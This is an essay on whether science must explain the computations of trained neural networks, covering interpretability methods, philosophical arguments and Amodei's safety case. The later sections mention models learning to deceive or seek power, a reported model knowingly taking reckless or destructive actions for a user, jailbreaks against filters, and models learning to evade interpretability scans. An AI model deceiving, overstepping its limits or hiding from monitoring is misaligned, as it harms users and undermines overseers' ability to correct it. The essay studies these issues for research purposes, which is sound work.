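# Whether science must explain how trained neural networks compute

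## What is known and not known about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, which a computer has tuned until the function fits a set of examples. These networks run chatbots, sort photographs and predict the shapes of proteins. Their makers can read every number and repeat any calculation exactly, but they mostly cannot explain, in terms a person could follow, how those numbers turn a question into an answer.

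People disagree about whether anyone must explain how trained networks compute. Some think that AI researchers have not done their job until they can explain the systems they build, and that safety also requires the explanation. Others reply that knowing the design and the training is already understanding, or that engineering and testing should come first, or that people who merely use networks have no reason to look inside. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using "understand" and "necessary" to mean different things.

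### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed rule to the sum, and passes the result to other units. Engineers call the constant a bias, but it counts as a weight here because training sets it too. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the input. The numbers that pass between units while the network processes an input are its activations, and these change with every input. Weights and activations together make up the network's internals, as opposed to its inputs and outputs.

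A network gets its weights from training, not from a programmer entering them by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, its only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6, and w starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is too low by 4. If we measure the error as (2w − 6)², its slope is 4(2w − 6), or −16 at w = 1, so the error falls as w grows. If the programmer has chosen to subtract 0.05 times the slope from w in each round, the first round gives w = 1.8 and the next two give 2.28 and 2.568, approaching 3.

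The programmer wrote the error measure, the step size and the loop, but the number 3 appears nowhere in the code. Although anybody can predict the final value of w in this toy example, that quickly stops being true as the number of weights grows, and a large language model (a network trained to continue text) has billions of them. The weights make up a second program, which nobody wrote, separate from the one people wrote to search for them.

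People write all the mechanisms in ordinary software. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture (the pattern in which the units connect), the broad type of data and the training method, but they don't design the mechanism that results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that humans specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

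The comparison with plants accurately describes how networks originate, but it is misleading about how well researchers can observe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, rerun any experiment with identical results and alter any number at any step, a degree of access that biologists lack. Researchers still have to study the network by conjecture and experiment, as they would something found in nature. Developers also have more control over the result than gardeners do, because the training examples they choose strongly influence the network's outputs. But those examples specify only the outputs, not how the network computes them.

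Developers know the training procedure, because they wrote it, but they know less about why it works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts deep networks with linear models, which only compute a weighted sum of their inputs. One can prove that training a linear model settles on a single solution, but he wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would succeed on a new problem.

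### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr sorted questions about any information-processing system into three levels, which help identify what is not known about a trained network. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe them, the computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

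A cash register computes totals. It might add in decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying, or in binary, and either procedure could run on cogs or transistors. Someone who knows that the machine adds, and knows how each cog turns, still has to work out which procedure it follows.

For a neural network the implementation level holds hardly any secrets. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the arithmetic of a whole layer fits on two lines:

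h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the activations that enter the layer, with one column of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text, and h″ stands for the activations that leave it. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the large one) transforms each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. The equations follow Barez and colleagues, who omit a rescaling step and define Attention and MLP in a few more lines. Given the weights, a person with enough time could compute any output by hand.

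Developers also know the task they chose for the network, such as predicting the next piece of text. They know what they trained it to do on the training examples, but they do not necessarily know what function it computes on inputs unlike those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations at the computational level as well as the algorithmic one.

Researchers know what task a network was trained on and what arithmetic it performs, but for large networks they understand only small parts of the algorithm that connects the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, as on a twelve-hour clock. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network learned to use a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood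 this only in retrospect, even though they could see the task and every weight the whole time.

Everyone in the dispute can accept that developers know the task and the arithmetic. Some consider that knowledge enough to say that people already understand neural networks. Others say that nobody knows how networks work, by which they mean that nobody knows the algorithm a trained network uses.

### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

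Different algorithms can do the same task. The two networks below both compute exclusive-or and are small enough to check by hand. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each network has two inner units, h1 and h2, and one output unit. Every unit follows the "step" rule, which gives 1 if the unit's sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Network A:

- h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
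- h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
- output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

Network B:

- h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)
- output = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

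The outputs agree on all four inputs that belong to the task, but the inner columns differ. Network A works from the total of its inputs. Its h1 fires if the total is above 0.5, its h2 fires if the total is above 1.5, and its output unit fires if h1 does and h2 does not. In effect, it counts the inputs that are on and responds when the count is exactly one. Network B compares its inputs without forming a total. Its h1 fires if x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5, its h2 fires if x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.5, and its output unit fires if either of them does. When each input is zero or one, "exactly one of them is on" and "the two differ" are equivalent.

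The two networks can give different answers when an input is something other than 0 or 1. At (2, 0) the total is 2, so both inner units of A fire and A gives 0. The first input is clearly the larger, so B gives 1. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0. None of these answers is strictly a mistake, because exclusive-or has no defined value for such inputs. But someone who tested one network on the four proper inputs and then swapped in the other could get an unexpected answer if an input were 2.

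Each network has only nine weights, counting the constants, so one can work out the algorithm from them in about a minute. One could also find the difference by chance, by trying (2, 0) without looking at the weights. The example therefore proves that four correct answers do not determine the algorithm, but not that testing fails. The extent to which more and better tests could make up for this is a separate question.

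Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own. The explanation "it compares the two inputs" is behaviourally faithful to network A on the four inputs, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because A works differently.

A and B are tidier than the networks training usually produces, because a person chose their weights to give every unit a clear job. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two inner layers of three units each, on exclusive-or. They asked what algorithm it carried out and where in the network that algorithm sat. They found 85 different portions of the network that each computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. For each portion, there were on average more than 500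 ways of reading the units as logic gates, all consistent with the activations. It may therefore be wrong to speak of "the" algorithm a network carries out, at least by the standards of proof they tested. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks on toy tasks and that the problem might be smaller in larger networks, though they want to see that demonstrated.

### The tools for studying internals

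Interpretability is research that tries to explain in human terms how a network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover, from a trained network's internals, the algorithm it carries out. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic interpretability work to deal with the internals and to establish causes by intervening on them, for instance by switching a unit off and seeing what changes.

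The exclusive-or networks show why intervention is useful. Holding h2 at 0 turns network A into a plain "or", which also outputs 1 for (1, 1). Holding h2 at 0 in network B makes it output 1 only for (1, 0). The same intervention changes the two networks differently, even though they give identical outputs on all four inputs when intact.

Some researchers break a network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering. Others start with a concept they expect the network to use and look for the parts that correspond to it.

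To search a network for a concept, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. A probe on the inner units of network B could distinguish the input (0, 1) from (1, 0), but a probe on those of network A could not, because both inputs produce the same activations there. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

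Reverse engineering is difficult because single units in large networks seldom have one identifiable function. The same unit may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, usually spread over many units, that represent something identifiable, such as a word's language. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a very long list. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. It does not label the features, so people, or language models they use, have to infer from examples what each one represents.

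A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step of computation, and circuit tracing is the attempt to follow these steps from input to output. Amodei gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one from them. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the bridge then came up in the model's replies about other things.

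### What "necessary" can mean, and for whom

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers demanded interpretability in papers for various reasons, such as trust, causal insight and fairness, and often treated its value as self-evident. The word "necessary" is used just as loosely.

Someone who says that trained networks must be explained may mean that AI research cannot count as a science, or as a complete one, without such explanations. This is a claim about the purpose of science, so its truth does not depend on whether any network is harmful.

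The claim may instead mean that some practical goal cannot be reached without the explanation, in which case it is incomplete until the speaker names the goal. Building capable systems does not qualify, because Sharkey and colleagues state that AI capabilities do not depend on human understanding of the mechanisms. Barez and colleagues offer better candidates. They think mechanistic analysis becomes necessary when someone has to verify how a model produces a behaviour, or establish that it lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Any easier method that achieves the named goal would refute the claim. The claim also needs evidence that understanding a model's internals achieves the goal, and Barez and colleagues concede that the supposed link from mechanistic understanding to safer systems remains largely untested.

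The scientific and practical meanings can overlap, depending on how one defines understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. By that definition, an explanation that served no such goal would not count as understanding. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, regardless of how they use it.

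A science can need an explanation that nobody has a duty to provide. Linguistics needs an account of how children acquire grammar, but no linguist wrongs anybody by failing to supply one. A duty has to belong to someone, and normally it is also owed to someone. When a bank turns down a loan because of a network's score, the applicant may well be owed an explanation. Lipton, discussing the right to explanation then under debate in the European Union, thought that a useful explanation would have to rest on claims that could turn out false and give the person a way to contest them. Such an explanation is very different from a map of the network's circuits, and the bank might be able to provide it without one.

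The duty to explain how a network computes could fall on the research field, the developer, the deployer or the user. The field would bear it collectively, so it would be enough for some researchers to do the work. The developer decided to make the network, trained it and holds its weights. A deployer is a person or organisation that puts a network made by others into use, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system. The user enters the question or reads the result. An argument that applies to one of these parties need not apply to the others. For example, a hospital may have good reason not to study a network's circuits even if the field has good reason to do so.

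Organizations also differ in how closely they can examine a network. Studying its internals requires access to the activations and the means to intervene on them, and Barez and colleagues note that deployed systems often allow neither. A hospital that can only send queries to a developer's servers cannot have a duty to trace circuits, though it may have a duty to ask the developer what is known about the system, or to buy a different one. If the developer has published the weights, the hospital can no longer cite lack of access as a reason not to trace circuits, but it can still cite cost and lack of expertise.

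## The case that explaining trained networks is a duty of science

Even if no hospital ever has a reason to trace a circuit, AI research as a whole may be failing at its job for as long as nobody can explain how trained networks work. One can piece the argument for this view together from several authors:

1. A science has to explain the phenomena in its domain.
2. The abilities of trained networks, such as translating text or recognising objects in photographs, are phenomena that call for explanation.
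3. The architecture and the training procedure do not explain these abilities.
4. AI research is the field best placed to explain them.
5. So AI research has to explain how trained networks do what they do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to claiming that science must explain phenomena. They follow the philosopher Henk de Regt in holding that science aims to understand phenomena by explaining them, but an aim is weaker than an obligation.

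In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah argued for treating the abilities of networks as phenomena to study. If an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what networks do, he said, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues take a similar view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They think that new sciences often start when nature presents something existing tools can neither predict nor explain, and that neural networks put researchers in the same position even though people made them.

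The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* supports the premise about design by pointing out that training goes directly from an objective to a set of weights, with nothing like source code in between. This is the most disputed premise, since some people think that knowing the objective and the architecture is enough.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says AI researchers should be as ambitious in explaining networks as biologists are in explaining living things. Networks ought to be easier to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

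These authors differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. According to the 80,000 Hours description of the episode, Olah finds our ignorance of how networks work "both absurd and unacceptable", but that is the programme's wording. In the interview, he calls how they work a question that is "crying out to be answered". Potts thinks AI "urgently" needs scientific theories. Simon and colleagues defend theory as a goal worthy of effort. They mostly say that the work is urgent or worthwhile, which does not by itself make it a duty.

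### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should investigate complex networks the way life scientists investigate organisms. They are responding to explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making opaque systems understandable. They describe the field as following a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match a method to each.

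One such method, LIME, approximates a classifier with a simple linear model to show which features of an input mattered most to its classification. Counterfactual explanations tell people which changes to the input would have produced the result they wanted. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn that a higher income would have been enough. Kästner and Crook think both are useful, but neither shows how the parts of a network work together, so they don't let anyone predict what the network will do in a new kind of situation. Using more of these methods doesn't help much if their results aren't connected. Kästner and Crook compare such methods to EEG, which measures electrical potentials in the brain but cannot show its structure.

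They illustrate the gap with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when it had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. A method that highlights the important part of the image would point to the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake understandable. Olah describes one that responds to the colour yellow, the word "yellow" and even the word "lemon".

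Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen this fault. That claim seems too strong, because anyone who thought to put a label on an apple could have found the fault without examining any units. But knowing about the units gave researchers a reason to expect the same fault with other objects and words.

Kästner and Crook want to borrow strategies from the life sciences, including decomposition, localisation and recomposition. Researchers break an ability down into simpler functions, find the parts that perform each function, and then rebuild the mechanism to see whether it works as they think it does. The main example is work by Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible and sorted the units in the first five layers into families, such as those that respond to lines, curves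 or colour contrasts. They traced the connections from the curve units back to the input and found a circuit of about 50,000 weights.

These units might have been responding to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general, so the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that they still responded when the fill and colour changed. One of them then designed a curve detector with the same structure and set its weights by hand. It responded to images much as the trained circuit did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That seems right for the curve circuit, but detecting curves is an early step in classifying an image, and they treat the case only as a proof of principle.

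Kästner and Crook want such explanations largely for practical reasons, above all safety, so much of their case would fail if an easier method made networks equally safe. They also have scientific reasons. Researchers use networks to predict protein folding, neural activity and the behaviour of particles, and some philosophers worry that these models predict well without helping scientists understand the phenomena. Scientists might gain that understanding by working out what the networks have learned. Kästner and Crook also think that the dispute over whether language models have knowledge or represent the world depends partly on facts about the models' internal structure, so it is hard to settle by argument alone.

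They admit that this kind of research takes a lot of time, money and skill, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They want it to complement explainable AI rather than replace it.

### What counts as an explanation of a network

If science has to explain networks, it needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because it applies the methods of natural science to objects that are both artificial and mathematical. An interpretability researcher starts with the equations, whereas a physicist studying the weather has to find equations that fit the observations.

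Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, one that closes the gap between what we expected and what happened. They connect understanding with compression. A table of an idealised pendulum's positions over time would be endless, but one equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. A network that copes with inputs outside its training data must have picked up regularities in that data, so a good explanation of the network should be much shorter than a list of its outputs. Brevity isn't sufficient, however, since compressing a document into a zip file makes it shorter without helping anyone understand it.

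They then set four requirements for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- It is about the model, meaning the network itself, and not the larger system around it, which may include search tools or other models.
- It is "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- It is causal and mechanistic, so it follows the steps from input to output without gaps.
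- It is falsifiable, so some observation could prove it wrong.

Network A from the previous section, which computes exclusive-or by counting its inputs, illustrates the four requirements. Saying that A outputs 1 because its purpose is to compute exclusive-or fails the causal requirement, since a purpose is not a step in the computation. The unit-by-unit description of how A counts meets all four, and one way to test it is to hold h2 at 0.

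The requirements determine whether an explanation is of the right kind. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi examine what makes one explanation better than another.

The restriction to the model has a drawback, which they acknowledge. People usually deal with whole systems, and these systems are what act in the world. If an assistant searches the web, runs code and consults other models, a perfect explanation of its network may still leave some of its abilities unexplained. The duty to explain what AI can do would then require more than mechanistic interpretability.

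Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, raise the more basic objection that neural networks are already explainable. They argue that four standard accounts of scientific explanation each apply to networks as they would to anything else. On one account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. On another, it is to describe the entities and activities that regularly bring the event about. A very long deduction or a mechanism with a billion parts may be harder to understand, but it still explains the event.

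Erasmus and colleagues conclude that many people who ask for explainable networks really want explanations they can understand. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one. By their standards, a network's complete arithmetic would seem to explain its output, even if people learned little from reading it.

The meaning of "explanation" affects the argument. If sciences only have to explain phenomena, and the arithmetic counts as an explanation, then AI research has already done its duty. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that a science should produce explanations people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi in effect accept this premise, because they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps somebody understand.

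### Prediction and understanding

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, lists prediction, explanation and understanding as separate goals that a science may have. A harbour master with good records of past tides can predict the next high water without knowing that the moon affects the tides. An explanation is a special kind of description of a phenomenon, and understanding is something that a person or a scientific community achieves.

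Thompson gives an example from research on hearing. Neuroscientists traditionally build a model to express a hypothesis, such as that the brain encodes the frequencies and timing of a sound together. If that model matches recordings of brain activity better than models that treat the two separately, the scientists have learned something about hearing. A network trained to classify sounds may match the recordings better still. But training produced the network's intermediate steps, so nobody knows in advance what hypothesis it expresses. Critics complain that the scientists then have two things they don't understand, the brain and the network.

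In trained networks, prediction is unusually separate from understanding. Anyone who has the weights can predict a network's output for a given input by running a copy, without understanding how the network computes it. Thompson repeats an old joke that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. If science aimed only to predict single outputs, AI researchers would be finished with every network once it was trained.

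People who want explanations of networks usually want them to cover inputs nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network whose workings are unknown to an oracle. One might trust an oracle because it has been right before, but it gives no reasons relevant to the subject of its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the reasons for a network's answer lie in its internal mechanism, and that researchers should be able to use those reasons to judge the answer.

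A sceptic could reply that this is still prediction, only over a wider range of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, as the ability to use knowledge of mechanisms for prediction and other practical ends, is close to this view. But once the small transformer had learned modular addition, anybody could predict its outputs by doing the sums, and researchers still wanted to know how it produced them. Those who think it was worth finding out that the network used a Fourier transform, even if nobody ever uses the finding, value understanding for its own sake. The scientific argument has little force for people who do not, which leaves only the practical arguments.

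People can easily believe they understand something when they don't, a weakness that prediction lacks. Thompson cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding often feels just like the pleasure of misunderstanding. De Regt likewise separates the feeling of understanding from the ability to use a theory and from understanding the phenomenon itself. Someone can learn to apply even a wrong theory fluently.

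This is a real danger for interpretability, which Simon and colleagues describe as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that researchers fool themselves very easily and should check their insights against objective tasks. So even researchers who value explanation for its own sake need predictions to find out whether an explanation is true.

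### Potts's reply to "analysis is overrated"

Potts often hears that analysis is overrated. People who hold this view tend to regard AI as engineering, and they say engineers go by concrete results, not something as nebulous as understanding. A more moderate version is that, at this early stage, gathering evidence in a messy way is more efficient than stopping to look for deeper theories.

Potts grants that it may be reasonable not to invest too heavily in any particular kind of interpretability research. But he thinks being sceptical of theories in general is a bad bet in the long run, because deep causal theories "always" lead to new hypotheses, techniques and products. He compares doing without scientific theories to epidemiologists doing without genetics, or structural engineers doing without models of wind shear.

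Structural engineers depend on theory, so the comparison with them answers the claim that engineering doesn't need it. The comparison has less force against the moderate version of that claim. Simon and colleagues point out that people built steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics, and that they built aeroplanes by trial and error, which later helped to motivate aerodynamic theory. Both theories turned out to be valuable, and thermodynamics explained much more than engines, but engineers had already made a great deal of progress without them.

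"Always" is also hard to defend. Potts lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption and theoretical physics before the atomic bomb. The list includes only fields that became useful, so it can't show how often dismissed fields do. Potts also judges these fields by their uses, so the list is better evidence that theory is worth pursuing than that science has a duty to explain.

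### Whether a science must explain everything in its domain

No one could reasonably demand an explanation of everything that every network does, just as geology does not need to explain the shape of every pebble. Thompson notes that an explanation concerns a particular phenomenon rather than a whole object, so a request to explain the brain must be shorthand for explaining the phenomena it is involved in. Anyone who asks for an explanation of a language model likewise has to say which of its abilities they want explained.

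Defenders of the argument mostly agree that an explanation need not include every detail. Simon and colleagues say their theory should not try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. Kästner and Crook think researchers can learn useful things about a model with 175 billion weights without examining each one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, since someone who wants guarantees about a model needs more precision than someone making a crude change to it.

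The premise is more plausible if it says only that a science must explain the important and recurring phenomena in its domain. The argument then depends heavily on whether different networks work in similar ways. If each network solved its task differently, explaining one would be like writing a detailed history of a single pebble. Olah reports that the same features and circuits form in image networks with different architectures and training data. Kästner and Crook cite a theoretical principle that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to converge on similar solutions. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks represent things more similarly as they grow larger and perform better, but caution that nobody knows how far this extends and that the result depends on how one measures similarity. This evidence is encouraging but doesn't yet establish that findings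 about one network will generally hold for others.

More than one kind of explanation could satisfy a duty of science. Simon and colleagues hope for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts broad quantities such as a network's performance over the course of training. If it succeeded, AI research would be a mature science in one respect, but people might still not know what algorithm a given network uses to translate a sentence. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, add a "psychology" that studies capabilities and goals, and expect researchers to need all three.

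### Whether an artefact is a proper object of science

One could object that trained networks are artefacts, like clocks, and therefore give science nothing to discover. People usually explain an artefact by saying what its designer meant each part to do, so even a broken clock that puzzles its owner is not a mystery of nature.

The objection fails because nobody meant the parts of a trained network to do anything in particular. Science has also gained from studying artefacts. Aerodynamic theory, which began partly as an attempt to understand aeroplanes, also explains how birds fly.

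*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that people should use AI to ask what thinking is, even without a practical reason. Bau thinks that AI gives people their first example of intelligence other than their own, and one that they can take apart. He argues from the history of the telescope. Galileo showed the Venetian Senate that his telescope could make distant ships visible, an ability with obvious military uses. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

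A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to inform the great debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction strengthens his argument by giving researchers a reason to study networks in particular, rather than just anything unexplained. That reason assumes we can learn something about thinking in general from networks. Simon and colleagues think we may, but they note that the extent to which artificial and biological networks form similar representations remains controversial.

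Unlike natural objects, networks can be replaced, and a developer may retire a model before anybody has finished studying it. Kästner and Crook answer that findings about one language model may well carry over to the next. They even see an advantage in slow research, because politicians would have more time to react if society required some mechanistic explanation before adopting a consequential system. They add that developers could build networks that are easier to study. AI researchers can therefore also meet their obligation by changing what they build, which a biologist trying to understand the liver cannot do.

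### From worth doing to owed, and by whom

Olah says it would be sad if people lived happy lives in a world they didn't understand, even if their AI systems were safe, and that he "aesthetically" prefers a future in which they do understand it. That is a good reason to study networks, but it doesn't create a duty to do so, because people who don't share his preference do no wrong by ignoring it.

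The argument is stronger if "has to" refers to a standard within science. A chess player has to try to win, because someone who doesn't try is playing badly. Similarly, a science that leaves the central phenomena of its domain unexplained is doing badly as a science. This supports a real obligation, but only for people who are doing science, and an AI engineer can say that they never claimed to be doing it.

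Even if engineers don't call themselves scientists, the phenomena remain unexplained, so the obligation would pass to whoever does take up the science. They need not be computer scientists, since Simon and colleagues observe that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the study of deep learning. AI researchers are well placed to do the work because they know how networks are made and often have access to them, but that doesn't make them solely responsible. People also can't leave the work entirely to AI. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved in any breakthrough, and if the aim is for people to understand networks, some people will have to follow the explanation even if an AI finds it.

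None of this obliges any particular researcher to study internals. Thompson describes science as a slow, social project, and a field can understand something that most of its members do not. Potts says that if he were sceptical about analysis, he would hope someone else was willing to take the opposite position. He is asking sceptics only to tolerate the work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a blog post by Neel Nanda and fellow interpretability researchers, advises people to choose problems according to their comparative advantage, which for many will be in other areas. In the comments, one reader went further and hesitated to encourage curiosity at all, saying that it had driven much of the progress that makes AI dangerous.

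A duty shared by a whole field can easily go undone, since every researcher may have a good reason to leave it to somebody else. The people who decide on funding, hiring and access to model weights are best placed to prevent this.

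## The practical case: safety, faults and accountability

Many people who don't care whether AI research counts as a complete science still want someone to understand trained networks, because they worry about the harm these systems could do. Amodei made this practical case in April 2025, in the essay that compares AI systems to things people grow. He gave six reasons, some of which depend much more than others on knowing how the networks work internally. He isn't neutral, because his company, Anthropic, sells models that he admits it doesn't understand, funds research into how they work, and hopes to profit from that research too.

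### Amodei's six reasons

Amodei's main worry is that a model could learn during training to deceive people or seek power, without anyone intending it. Developers already look for this by interacting with models, but a deceptive model would presumably give deceptive answers. He compares the method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants evidence from a model's internals because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, so the debate about these risks rested on theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable. He thought clear proof was most likely to come from studying internals, and such proof might settle the debate.

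Anthropic has since published a small example of such evidence. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, but the analyses helped to distinguish knowing transgressions from blunders. The two probably need different remedies.

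Misuse is a different problem, because the model does what a malicious user wants, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Developers put filters on models, but users find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden answers. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei hopes that people who could see inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

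Trial and error has improved since Amodei wrote. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, whereas the human contest had taken weeks to months. But finding more weaknesses doesn't show that none are left, and Amodei wants to examine models' internals to get that assurance.

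He also writes that people avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't fully limit its behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Tests estimate how often errors happen, whereas he hopes that interpretability will limit which errors are possible. The difference matters most when errors are rare. A network that fails in one case out of 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Similar confidence that a network fails less than once in a million cases would require about three million tests without a failure, and the result would hold only for cases like those in the tests.

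An explanation of the mechanism could in principle cover every case, as a proof about an adding machine covers every sum. Engineers can also limit the damage without knowing anything about the network, for example by building an infusion pump that never exceeds a certain dose, whatever the network recommends.

In some fields the law requires an explanation. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where he calls the opacity of models "literally a legal blocker". Understanding a model's internals would let a lender give the real reasons for a decision rather than a plausible story. But a lender may not need a large network, and could use a simpler model whose workings people can read.

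Scientific insight is a more hopeful reason, which Kästner and Crook also give. Amodei's example is the prediction of DNA and protein sequence data, where people often can't make sense of the patterns that networks find. Such insight can also come from studying a network's behaviour. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ségerie (2023) pointed out that Go players learn strategies from Go programs by studying how the programs play, not by interpreting their weights. He also cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero in which researchers probed only for concepts that an older chess program already used, and gained no fundamental new insight. Two years later, Amodei thought recent papers had shown that interpretability could help people understand biological patterns.

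The last reason is that people may one day have to judge whether an AI system is sentient. Amodei would count computation similar to that in animal or human brains as possible evidence that a system deserves moral consideration. He thinks people couldn't rely on the system's own reports, since developers might accidentally have trained it to pretend to be fine. Behaviour seems an especially poor guide here, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. But examining a system's internals can only help if people have a theory of which computations matter, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

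### The comparison with a medical scan

Amodei hopes that developers will eventually have an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan the model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

In a footnote, Amodei also compares interpretability to a test set, a collection of examples that developers keep out of training so that they can check whether a network has learned something general or only memorised its training examples. He wants interpretability to be a similarly independent check on whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. If developers trained a model to produce good scans, it might learn to hide its problems from the scan. He therefore advises them to be very hesitant about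 training on interpretability results, and not to consult the scan too often while they train a model, because every adjustment they make in response leaks a little information about the scan into the training. The medical comparison is limited because repeated scanning and retraining gradually makes the scan less reliable, whereas a doctor can repeat a scan as often as the patient needs.

A scan also requires less understanding than a full explanation does. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces thoughts, and a probe that reliably detected lying would be useful even to a developer who did not know how the network generated the lies. Someone could therefore accept most of Amodei's practical reasons without seeing a need to recover the network's algorithm.

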